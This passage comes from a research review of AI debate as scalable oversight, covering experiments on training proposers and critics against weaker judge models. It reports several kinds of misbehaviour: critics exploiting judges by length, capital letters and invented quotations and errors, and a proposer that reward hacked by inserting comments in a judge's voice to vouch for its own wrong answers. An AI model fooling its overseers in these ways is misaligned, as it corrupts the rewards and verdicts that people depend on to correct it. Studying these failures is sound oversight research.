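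This is limited evidence that the 2024 finding extends to debaters who choose their own answers. Debate beat consultancy in only one of the 16 conditions that Elasky and Nakasako compared, and lost in 11. On ARC-AGI, selection improved debate only to the point where the judge did about as well as when it saw the proposed answer and no speeches.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which Elasky and Nakasako wrote with Naman Goyal three months later, attributes their most alarming figure to ambiguous questions and faulty tests. In a format where two GPT-5-mini proposers each defended a solution to a programming problem, the judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions after debate, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% with no speeches. Some of those solutions could have been reasonable programs that a faulty test had marked as wrong. The same problem would matter in training,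 because a critic could earn reward by pointing out that a program fails a faulty test.

### When an untrained critic helps

The May study used cleaner tasks and no selection. It compared consultancy with debate for five pairs of models, on 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. The critic chose whether to agree with the proposer. The study scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every answer scores badly.

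Debate helped only where the critic classified answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims. The researchers measured checking by counting how often the judge had worked through the problem on its own in samples of correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
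| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than after consultancy and rejected correct answers about as often. That is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the proposer for an error.

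Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the study can't show which one matters more. The size of the gain also depends on the judge. With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points. With the original prompt but a judge model as large as the debaters, it fell to 3.3, because the stronger judge could find more of the errors without help.

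### What this predicts for trained debaters

Training should help as long as it keeps the critic better than the judge at finding errors. The critic should improve with practice, while a frozen judge will not. If the proposer's mistakes also become harder to spot, the judge will need the critic more.

But a critic's ability to classify answers helps only if the judge can use it. In the May study, the critic was free to agree, so the judge could learn a lot from its stance alone. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after debate was within 3 points of the critic's. A critic that earns reward only when the judge rejects an answer has no reason to agree with any answer. A judge that followed its stance would reject every answer. Because the stance would carry no information, the judge would have to learn something from the objections themselves.

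Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that this is possible, since adding a critic made the proposer more accurate even though the critic was prompted never to concede. The star-shaped network example shows how it could go wrong. The judge rewarded a confident calculation and missed the mistake in it.

The gpt-oss pair looks especially vulnerable because its judge seems to rely on the opinion of an equally good critic instead of checking for itself. That does no harm while the critic tries to be accurate. If training taught the critic to object to everything, the judge would probably do much worse than it did with no critic.

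*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends testing for both conditions before using debate to assign rewards. A long training run would also need later tests, because training can change how often the critic is right, and a critic that learns to sound more authoritative may also change how often the judge checks.

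## Reinforcement learning with small open models

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained both sides of a proposer-critic debate by reinforcement learning, which gives a critic far more practice than selection can. In the run where the judge's performance changed most, the proposer solved more problems correctly, but the judge became less accurate and increasingly rejected correct solutions.

### Two debates and two comparison runs

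The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 3 billion at a time. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model. In a second set of runs, the judge was the same Qwen model. The problems came from the two hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems.

The two-turn format has a solution and a critique. The four-turn format adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic. Each side reasons privately before its first speech. The researchers also tried having two proposers defend rival solutions, but the proposers often wrote essentially the same solution and then agreed or argued about trivial details.

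Two comparison runs trained the proposer without a critic. In the consultancy run, the judge read only the solution, and its verdict determined the reward. Unlike the consultants in earlier experiments, the proposer chose which answer to defend. Wells and colleagues expected this run to do worst, because a weak judge gives noisy rewards and a model may learn to exploit the judge's biases. In the other run, a solution earned reward if its final answer matched the answer key. They expected this run to do best, since it rewarded exactly what they wanted to improve. Debate would be useful if it came closer to this run's performance than consultancy did, without using the answer key.

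Each training step used 64 questions with eight debates on each. A run of 100 steps, twice as many as in Radhakrishnan's experiment, therefore involved about 51,000 debates. A four-turn run cost about $250 at the prices the researchers paid.

### What happened to the proposer and the judge

Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats ended with accuracy between that of consultancy and that of training on the answer key, as the researchers had predicted.

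With the Qwen judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart. The judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so even consultancy gave the proposer nearly the same rewards as the answer key would have, and a critic could add little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise found no benefit from critics that were no better than the judge at recognizing correct answers.

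In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps. Most of the decline came from the judge rejecting correct solutions. The same thing happened in the four-turn run with the stronger Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained a mistake. For example, it complained that one solution was "not sufficient as a proof". In the four-turn format, the critic also learned to call the solution correct in its first speech and then denounce it in its last, so the proposer had nothing to rebut on its turn and no chance to reply afterwards.

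Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic speaks last, and it earns reward only by persuading the judge to reject the solution, so it has no incentive to admit that a solution is correct. They expect other models and tasks to show similar behaviour under the same rules.

The first explanation fits the results well. The second is less complete, because the critic speaks last in both formats but the researchers describe the decline only for the four-turn runs. Speaking last may help the critic more when it can use an earlier speech to make the proposer less wary.

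The proposer-critic format also lacks a safeguard of assigned-answer debate, where both sides can adopt the same commanding tone and its effects may cancel out. Harsh criticism pushes every verdict toward rejection, and the proposer cannot offset this unless it can persuade the judge just as strongly to accept. The result resembles consultancy, except that the persuasive speaker is a critic arguing for rejection.

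### How the proposer can learn from a failing judge

As the earlier example with 100 questions showed, a judge that has become less accurate can still train the proposer, because the reward only needs to rank good answers above bad ones. The training algorithm makes this especially clear. It samples eight debates on the same question and subtracts the average proposer reward from each proposer's reward. An answer becomes more likely if it did better than the other attempts and less likely if it did worse. Let *p* be the share of correct answers among the attempts, *a* the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers and *b* its acceptance rate for wrong ones. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, the expected rewards after subtracting the average are

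correct answer: (1 − p)(a − b)

wrong answer: −p(a − b).

Only the gap *a − b* appears in these formulas, so lowering both acceptance rates by the same amount has no effect on the expected direction of training. Judge accuracy, by contrast, is

p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b),

which depends on how high the two rates are as well as on the gap between them.

The table below uses invented acceptance rates, calculated from the earlier formula for a fallible judge. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability σ(1.15 − *e*) and a wrong one with probability σ(−1.15 − *e*), where *e* measures how strongly the critic's exploit pushes the judge toward rejection. We also assume that 80% of the proposer's answers are correct.

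| Strength of the critic's exploit (e) | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 24% | 52 points | 76% |
| 1 | 54% | 10% | 43 points | 61% |
| 2 | 30% | 4% | 26 points | 43% |
| 4 | 5% | 1% | 5 points | 24% |

In the third row, the judge is wrong more than half the time, yet a correct answer is about seven times as likely to win as a wrong one. If six of the eight attempts at a problem are correct, the average expected reward across all eight is 0.235, so each correct answer scores about 0.065 above average and each wrong answer about 0.195 below. Training still pushes the proposer toward correct answers, but only half as strongly as in the first row.

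Judge accuracy can fall because the proposer improves. If the share of correct answers in the third row rises from 80% to 90% while the acceptance rates stay the same, judge accuracy drops from 43% to 37%, because the judge sees more correct answers, which it tends to reject. We therefore can't tell from a fall in judge accuracy alone how much useful information the reward has lost.

This protection has limits. In the last row, the gap has almost disappeared. If each verdict were independent, the judge would reject all eight attempts on about 69% of questions, compared with about 10% in the third row. The proposer would learn nothing from those questions, since every attempt would get the same reward. A critic that keeps improving its exploit could therefore stop the proposer from learning without ever making the judge prefer wrong answers. The runs by Wells and colleagues ended while proposer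 accuracy was still rising, so they don't show whether this would have happened.

A high acceptance rate can be just as uninformative. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes small Qwen models trained to win a judge's acceptance, with no opposing debater. On 1,319 grade-school math problems, the judge's acceptance rate for a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20% across three runs. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted about 64% of the wrong ones before training and 92% afterwards. Its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers can thus have differed by at most 36 points before training and 8 points afterwards. Unlike the four-turn proposer, this model received more reward without solving more problems.

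A developer without an answer key would have trouble interpreting either run. The acceptance rate could fall because the critic was finding real mistakes or because it was pressuring the judge into rejecting correct answers, and it could rise because the model was improving or because it was becoming more convincing. Wells and colleagues suggest periodically testing the judge on questions with known answers, although most training tasks would not have them. That test would have detected the four-turn judge's problem, but the developer would need to measure the two acceptance rates separately to know whether the proposer was still getting a useful signal.

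### Does it matter if only the critic is dishonest?

Wells and colleagues suggest that a format with dishonest critics might be acceptable if developers care only about the proposals, since a deployed model would usually answer without a debate. The researchers would still prefer a format that rewards everyone for honesty.

The critic may still become less honest, because one model plays both roles and habits learned in one may appear in the other. Kenton and colleagues, whose debaters also share weights, warn that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained also fabricated more evidence in tasks outside their training. Wells and colleagues measured proposal accuracy, which would not reveal a loss of honesty if the final answers stayed correct.

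They suggest penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time so that neither gets the last word. The second change should make it harder to save an attack for the end, but the critic would still earn reward only for rejection. The first change addresses that incentive, but somebody has to decide which objections are spurious. If the same weak judge decides, a critic that can make correct solutions look wrong may also be able to make bad objections look valid. The researchers are unsure whether such changes would produce a robust game or just uncover subtler failures.

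Replacing the judge with a panel is another option. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that diverse juries could reduce judge exploitation, but in their own experiments with untrained debaters, increasing the number of model judges from three to seven brought no reliable benefit, and deliberation among copies of the same model lowered accuracy. Exploits can also work across model families. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, after one round of training, judges from three families all accepted the model's answers to 255 questions for which they had not all accepted its earlier answers, so a panel of those judges would have been fooled too. For 117 of those questions, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

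### How much weight the Qwen runs can carry

The published curves come from one training run per condition, so small differences between debate and consultancy could be chance. Wells and colleagues say that their other experiments gave consistent results, but they had not yet run a larger analysis. They had also put more work into tuning the prompts for debate than for consultancy, partly because they were hoping for a positive result, so the comparison favours debate to an unknown extent.

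The problems may have been too easy for the model. Kenton and colleagues note that Qwen had largely mastered MATH before training, both as a solver and as a judge of solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues capped its reasoning at 768 tokens, which made the task hard enough to leave room for improvement. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from learning to fit a solution within the limit, an ability that any reward correlated with correctness could encourage. All the runs improved, including consultancy, which is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it. A model learning to solve problems that were previously beyond it might need more accurate rewards.

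The experiment also never trained the proposer against a frozen critic, so we can't tell whether the critic's training helped the proposer or whether any critic would have been enough. Arcadia Alignment, whose scalable oversight work shares a co-author with this study, saw no measurable benefit from strengthening the critic by selection. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with frozen critics suggest that training the critic does help, so the question is still open for reinforcement learning.

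These limits weaken the evidence for debate's benefits more than the evidence for judge exploitation. One run is enough to show that a critic can learn to make a judge reject correct answers, though not how often this will happen. The decline is less likely to be an accident of a single seed because it appeared with both judges and the critic's reward is an obvious cause. Kenton and colleagues also saw critics exploit their judge until the researchers imposed word limits.

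As of early December 2026, the researchers do not appear to have published a larger follow-up. They had said they were moving to cheaper training software, exploring formats in which the judge compares two proposals, and looking for harder datasets with answers they could still score automatically.

### Prover-estimator debate

Wells and colleagues say that their interest in giving the two debaters different jobs came partly from prover-estimator debate. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed this protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the false step. It works roughly as follows:

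1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that are supposed to support it.
2. The estimator states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover chooses the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken.
4. The two repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a trusted judge to check.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. In the older kind of debate, the opponent has to pick the false claim and will miss it nine times out of ten. An estimator can instead give each claim a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are right on average, and the prover can't gain an advantage by choosing a claim where they are too low, because it can't tell the claims apart either. The estimates also imply one expected error among the ten claims, so the estimator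 has good reason to doubt the conclusion without knowing which claim is false.

The protocol's guarantees require the estimator to respond as well as possible to the way the prover divides claims, and the judge to be reliable at the last step. They also require an honest prover to have an argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates change slightly. Otherwise, the estimator could defeat a sound argument by expressing a little extra doubt about every part of it.

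### A test in which the prover barely changed

Guan and Hou tested the protocol on multiple-choice questions about QuALITY stories. The prover claimed that one of the answers was correct and divided that claim into smaller ones. The prover and estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct but had separate weights during training. Two much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the trusted judge. They checked each final claim several times and took a majority vote.

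Training ran for up to 100 iterations, each with three debates per question. Every iteration updated the estimator, using the trusted judge's labels to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and an estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. The prover was updated by reinforcement learning only every fifth iteration, or at most about 20 times. It was rewarded for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged and for arguments that led to correct answers, and penalized for moving away from the original model.

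Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly learned its task. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout training, and its smoothed accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. The divergence between the trained prover and the original model remained almost flat, so training had hardly changed what the prover wrote. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

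The measurements therefore don't support the paper's claim that some of the learned strategies exploited the estimator. Training barely changed the prover, so it can't have learned much about its opponent, and its occasional wins look more like chance. For the same reason, these results reveal little about the effect of optimization pressure.

Guan and Hou also argue that the failure is structural and not just due to insufficient scale. Their best evidence is that models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The larger model took four days to complete 120 iterations, and its prover's reward still hovered near zero. This suggests that a somewhat bigger model alone would not have fixed the experiment. But if the update schedule was the same, the prover received only 24 updates in those 120 iterations, which is very little training for a complicated game.

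A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model shows more basic problems. The prover's first smaller claim did not represent the original claim, and the next was not directly related to the first. If the prover can't break down an argument sensibly, choosing the weakest part does not lead the judge to the point that matters. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it had the story. The prover has no skilled opponent to learn from if the estimator can't judge simple claims about a text it has been given.

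The reward was unreliable too. Guan and Hou report that noisy verdicts from the trusted judge left rewards only weakly correlated with correctness. In their untrained baseline, a few debates appeared to have perfect Brier scores because the estimator gave no valid probability, leaving nothing to score. The paper describes comparisons with direct answering and an older form of debate but reports results for neither, so it can't show that the estimator's role caused the failure.

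The most plausible explanation is that the models had too little capacity and effective training, and that noisy rewards made this worse. Guan and Hou list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and they did not construct any obfuscated arguments to test the protocol's main purpose. They match each observed failure to a violated assumption of the theory, so the theory's guarantees did not apply to this experiment, and the experiment does not show that the protocol fails when its assumptions hold.

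Guan and Hou's broader point is still reasonable. Reinforcement learning may not find honest play even when it is provably the best strategy, and a well-designed reward may still be too noisy for a model to learn from. For future tests, they recommend checking that the trusted judge's labels are stable and that the prover can produce coherent arguments before any reinforcement learning. They would then train the estimator separately until its probabilities were reliable, and test obfuscated arguments only after both players could learn together.

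## Reinforcement learning with a large model and a weaker judge

Guan and Hou's training hardly changed their prover, so it can't show what strong optimization does to debaters. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested much stronger optimization in a study published in August 2026. They trained a far more capable model, updated all of its weights, and continued training well past the point where the same model, trained without a critic, had learned to fool the judge. No other published study appears to have optimized debaters this strongly. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, but only after the researchers had stopped the critic from winning simply by writing more.

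### How the debaters trained

The debaters came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, and the researchers kept half of them for validation. The judge got about two-thirds of the problems right when it solved them itself. The debater model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run it was better at the problems than the judge.

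In the main experiment, a debate has one solution and one critique:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. The program collects eight separate verdicts.
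4. The proposer's reward, *r*, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The critique had to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. The solution and the private reasoning had no such limit. Each training batch was split about evenly between the two roles, and both halves updated the same weights.

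As in the Qwen experiment, the researchers also trained the proposer in two ways without a critic. The baseline used rewards based on the judge's verdicts on the solution alone, while the other method used rewards based on the answer key. Debate and the baseline used the answer key only for measurement.

### Measuring a judge when most answers are right

Judge accuracy is misleading when most answers are correct, so Kenton and colleagues measure the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the answer key. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the answer key, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

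A correct answer counts as a true positive (TP) if the judge accepts it and a false negative (FN) if the judge rejects it. A wrong answer counts as a false positive (FP) if the judge accepts it and a true negative (TN) if the judge rejects it. Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The counts below are invented, with 100 answers in each row.

| Situation | TP | FN | FP | TN | Judge accuracy | MCC |
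|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 60 answers correct | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 80% | 0.58 |
| After training, judge too lenient | 88 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 0.27 |
| After training, judge accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| After training, judge too harsh | 40 | 50 | 1 | 9 | 49% | 0.21 |

Judge accuracy rises from 80% in the first row to 90% in the second, even though the judge catches 30 of 40 wrong answers in the first and only 2 of 10 in the second. The MCC falls by more than half. In the third row, the MCC formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. The MCC is also low in the last row, where a critic has pushed the judge into rejecting correct answers, so the MCC can detect exploits that make the judge either too lenient or too strict.

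The MCC is closely tied to the gap that drives the proposer's learning. Let *p* again be the share of correct answers, *a* and *b* the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, and *q* its overall acceptance rate. Then

MCC = (a − b) · √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))).

The MCC is zero when *a* and *b* are equal. It also depends somewhat on how many answers are correct. With the same two acceptance rates, the judge in the first row would have an MCC of only 0.42 if 90 of the 100 answers were correct. This effect is small over the range in this experiment. A rise in proposer accuracy from 60% to 75% would lower the same judge's MCC only from 0.58 to 0.54.

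### With and without a critic

In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The judge accepted more wrong answers, and its MCC declined steadily. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

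| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by about 2 points. Switching from the baseline to the answer key raised it by almost 5, so the critic recovered 45% of that gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45.

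This figure is a ratio of small differences, and its denominator depends on a single run. If that run's true value were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the critic would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate peaked higher than the baseline, but warn that their calculation is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

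They consider the plateau more important than the extra 2 points, and that seems right. Finding a run's peak requires an answer key. A developer without one would probably train the baseline too long and end up with a worse model, whereas the stopping point matters much less with a critic.

The critic kept the judge's accuracy from falling but did not raise it, which is a more modest result than the 2024 finding that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. That may still be an achievement, since a stronger proposer's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

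The transcripts show that the baseline proposer had learned to insert comments, in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, saying that its own solution was sound. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One example in the paper asks in how many orders a secretary could type the letters left for the afternoon. Her boss puts nine letters on her pile, one at a time, and she always types the top one. By lunchtime she has typed the eighth. The proposer assumed that the ninth letter arrives after lunch and is typed first, which gives 128 orders. The correct answer is 704, because she may have typed the ninth letter before lunch or may receive it partway through the afternoon. The proposer's solution included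 the remark "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the paper's name for the critic), although this run had no critic. The judge followed the same steps and accepted 128.

A trained critic could catch errors of this kind. In one debate, the proposer minimized an expression at a value that its variables could never produce. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another debate, the critic objected to a correct solution over a special case that the proposer had handled properly, and the judge dismissed the objection.

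Slower learning may account for part of the difference between debate and the baseline. The researchers cut the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable. Only half of each batch trained the proposer. The researchers do not report a baseline with the same reduced rate. If the baseline had learned four times more slowly, impersonation would not have reached 90% until 120% of the run's length, after training had ended. The best evidence that the debate itself mattered is that adding a rebuttal made the judge more robust in the weakened-judge runs described below.

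Steady win rates can't show whether debaters have stopped learning, because both sides may be improving at the same pace. The researchers therefore matched each role against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The proposer improved for roughly the first 40% of the run and the critic for the first 25%, and neither improved consistently after that. They saw no clear sign of the cycles that worried Irving and colleagues, in which debaters forget how to expose lies. But they compared opponents only 5% of a run apart, which could miss a slower cycle.

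The study also supports the idea that judge exploits carry over between questions more easily than skill does. With only a fifth of the training problems, training on the answer key produced much larger gains on those problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller for the baseline's reward. The researchers suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a few exploitable questions in a large training set could teach a model to fool the judge on many others.

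### Why the critiques had to be short

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer, and it was soon winning on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The later success of debate training depended on a word limit designed to prevent this failure. The researchers still expect debate training to end in judge exploitation by default, at least with current models and formats.

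They trace the problem partly to the order of play. The critic sees the solution before it writes and can tailor its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack the critic might make. Length was easy for the critic to exploit, and Khan and colleagues had capped the length of sampled arguments for the same reason. Reinforcement learning made the weakness much more damaging because the critic could keep getting better at exploiting it.

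The limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, with similar training dynamics and peak accuracy. The critic still used other tactics to win votes, such as bold type, capital letters and claims that the judge must reject the solution because of a "catastrophic" flaw. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but proposer accuracy held up. The researchers report no runs between the 150-word limit and no limit, so the length at which training breaks down is unknown.

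Limiting the critic's word count protects the judge but can also keep useful information from it. On a competition problem, 150 words are often enough to identify the decisive error. They may not be enough for a subtle gap in a long proof, or for a misleading step in an AI agent's record of a day's work. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit stops the critic from explaining such errors fully. Debate is meant for long, difficult work. There, a developer would have the most reason to relax the limit and, without an answer key, the most trouble noticing that the critic had come to control the judge's verdicts.

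### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues respond to worries about the critic's behaviour by noting that, after training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They therefore mostly don't care what the critic says, provided that the proposer learns to give correct and well-behaved answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the method can work as intended even if the critic lies.

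This reply fails in the runs without a word limit, where the critic's exploit ruined the proposer's accuracy, the measure that matters under it. In the small Qwen runs, accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so it was unclear whether a critic could do this much damage.

The earlier analysis of the proposer's reward explains why progress would stop, since a judge that rejects nearly everything gives the proposer little to learn from. It does not explain why accuracy would collapse. Training the critic may have changed the shared weights in ways that made the model worse at solving problems.

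The reply is stronger when the judge can still tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent. In one set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge and prompted the critic to mislead it. The critic invented errors, the judge often believed them, and the judge's MCC fell. Proposer accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. Some dishonesty from the critic is therefore tolerable, but a developer can learn how much only by measuring accuracy on questions with known answers.

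Deleting the critic's words also leaves the risk that a model playing both roles will carry the critic's dishonesty into its own answers. In their case for debate, the researchers hope that accurate rewards will prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model rewarded for one kind of misbehaviour, such as tampering with the tests for its code, becomes more inclined to misbehave in general. By the same reasoning, rewarding a model for false accusations could make it less honest elsewhere.

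Kenton and colleagues leave the effects on deception and scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) to future research. Giving the critic separate weights should largely avoid the problem, but they note that this would double the memory needed.

### A weaker judge and one more reply

To test how well debate works with a weaker judge, the researchers turned off Flash Lite's reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than fifty words, so it had little chance of solving a problem itself. They compared three formats: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a rebuttal from the proposer.

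The proposer exploited the weakened judge faster than the standard one. The judge's MCC was least stable without a critic and most stable with the rebuttal, and proposer accuracy was likewise lowest without a critic and highest with the rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the standard judge and a single critique. The MCC declined at a similar rate in those two cases, though it started lower with the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This fits the earlier analysis of the proposer's reward, in which a small but steady gap between acceptance rates slows learning without reversing it.

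This is the best evidence so far that rebuttals can help when debaters train by reinforcement learning. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from rebuttals, presumably because that judge was already staying accurate without them. In these debates the proposer could answer every accusation, unlike in the four-turn debates of the Qwen runs, where the critic spoke last and used that turn to denounce correct solutions.

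The debaters' behaviour was less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Against the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. In its rebuttals, the proposer replied in capital letters and made accusations of its own. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it could read a rebuttal. A simple program could catch the invented quotations by comparing them with the solution, much as the quotation tool did for QuALITY stories, but the researchers do not report trying one.

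These runs can't establish Kenton and colleagues' broader claim that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Handicapping the judge made it worse at judging and also widened the ability gap between judge and debater, so either change could have caused the faster hacking.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the effect of a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the effect of its lead over the model. Wang trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using eight different judges and no opponent. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges with greater ability before training were fooled less by the end of it, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the judge's lead over the model was only −0.30, too weak to rule out chance. In one planned comparison,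 a judge with a larger lead over its model was fooled three and a half times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead.

If the result depends on the judge's own quality, a judge won't necessarily become easier to fool when developers train a more capable model against it. But Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the model, so the study provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the debaters they oversee.

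### Rewards override prompts

The researchers also told the debaters to misbehave, to see whether training would correct them. In one case, they prompted the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Its accuracy began much lower than usual but reached a similar peak, with or without a critic, because the proposer learned to ignore the prompt and solve the problems.

Its early attempts to deceive were often clumsy, and it sometimes gave itself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In one printed example, it jumped to an answer of 1024 that its own working did not support. The judge ruled against it, but first miscalculated a root and at one point declared that 1024 was the known correct answer. The judge came so close to missing this crude error that it could easily miss a better-disguised one.

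The same treatment did not work on a critic prompted to always lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict, which kept fabricating errors until the end of training. The critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, so the reward encourages it to attack correct solutions, as the prompt instructs. The reward and the prompt conflict only when the solution is wrong and the prompt tells the critic to defend it.

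Training also overrode good instructions. The critic's default prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" and instructed it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by late training it rarely conceded anything and behaved the same way as critics prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

The recovery of the misaligned proposer is a success for the incentives, as Kenton and colleagues say, but it shows that a model comes to follow its reward instead of its prompt, which helps only where the reward favours honesty. They also call the test relatively mild. Ignoring an instruction is probably easier than unlearning a deceptive habit learned in earlier training, and they leave that harder case to future work.

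### Paying the critic for the truth

One apparent remedy is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict, rather than whenever the judge rejects a solution. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the answer key. They kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, in two experiments. In the first, they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly itself, which it learned to do reasonably well on new problems. In the second, they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

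The critic could therefore learn which solutions were right but had trouble persuading the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended not to change its verdicts. The task is also difficult because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. Even after a valid objection, the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which it can do only about two-thirds of the time.

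*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposed that a critic must be better than the judge at recognizing errors and that the judge must be able to check what the critic tells it. In that study, the two conditions always held or failed together. This experiment suggests that the first can hold without the second, since the critic learned to recognize errors but the judge benefited little. Better incentives alone may not fix that, even with perfect labels, which debate is not supposed to need. The same obstacle may explain why debate levelled off below training on the answer key, though the researchers say they do not know why.

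### Is an untrained critic enough?

Training a critic makes reinforcement learning slower, more expensive and harder to balance, but Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In their preliminary runs with frozen, prompted critics, the proposer did about the same as without a critic, or worse.

Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions to the same problem did not help either. The proposer exploited the judge faster than in the baseline. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments with assigned answers, by contrast, reading a case for each side accounted for most of debate's advantage over consultancy. However, two sampled solutions may both be wrong, and neither points out the other's mistakes.

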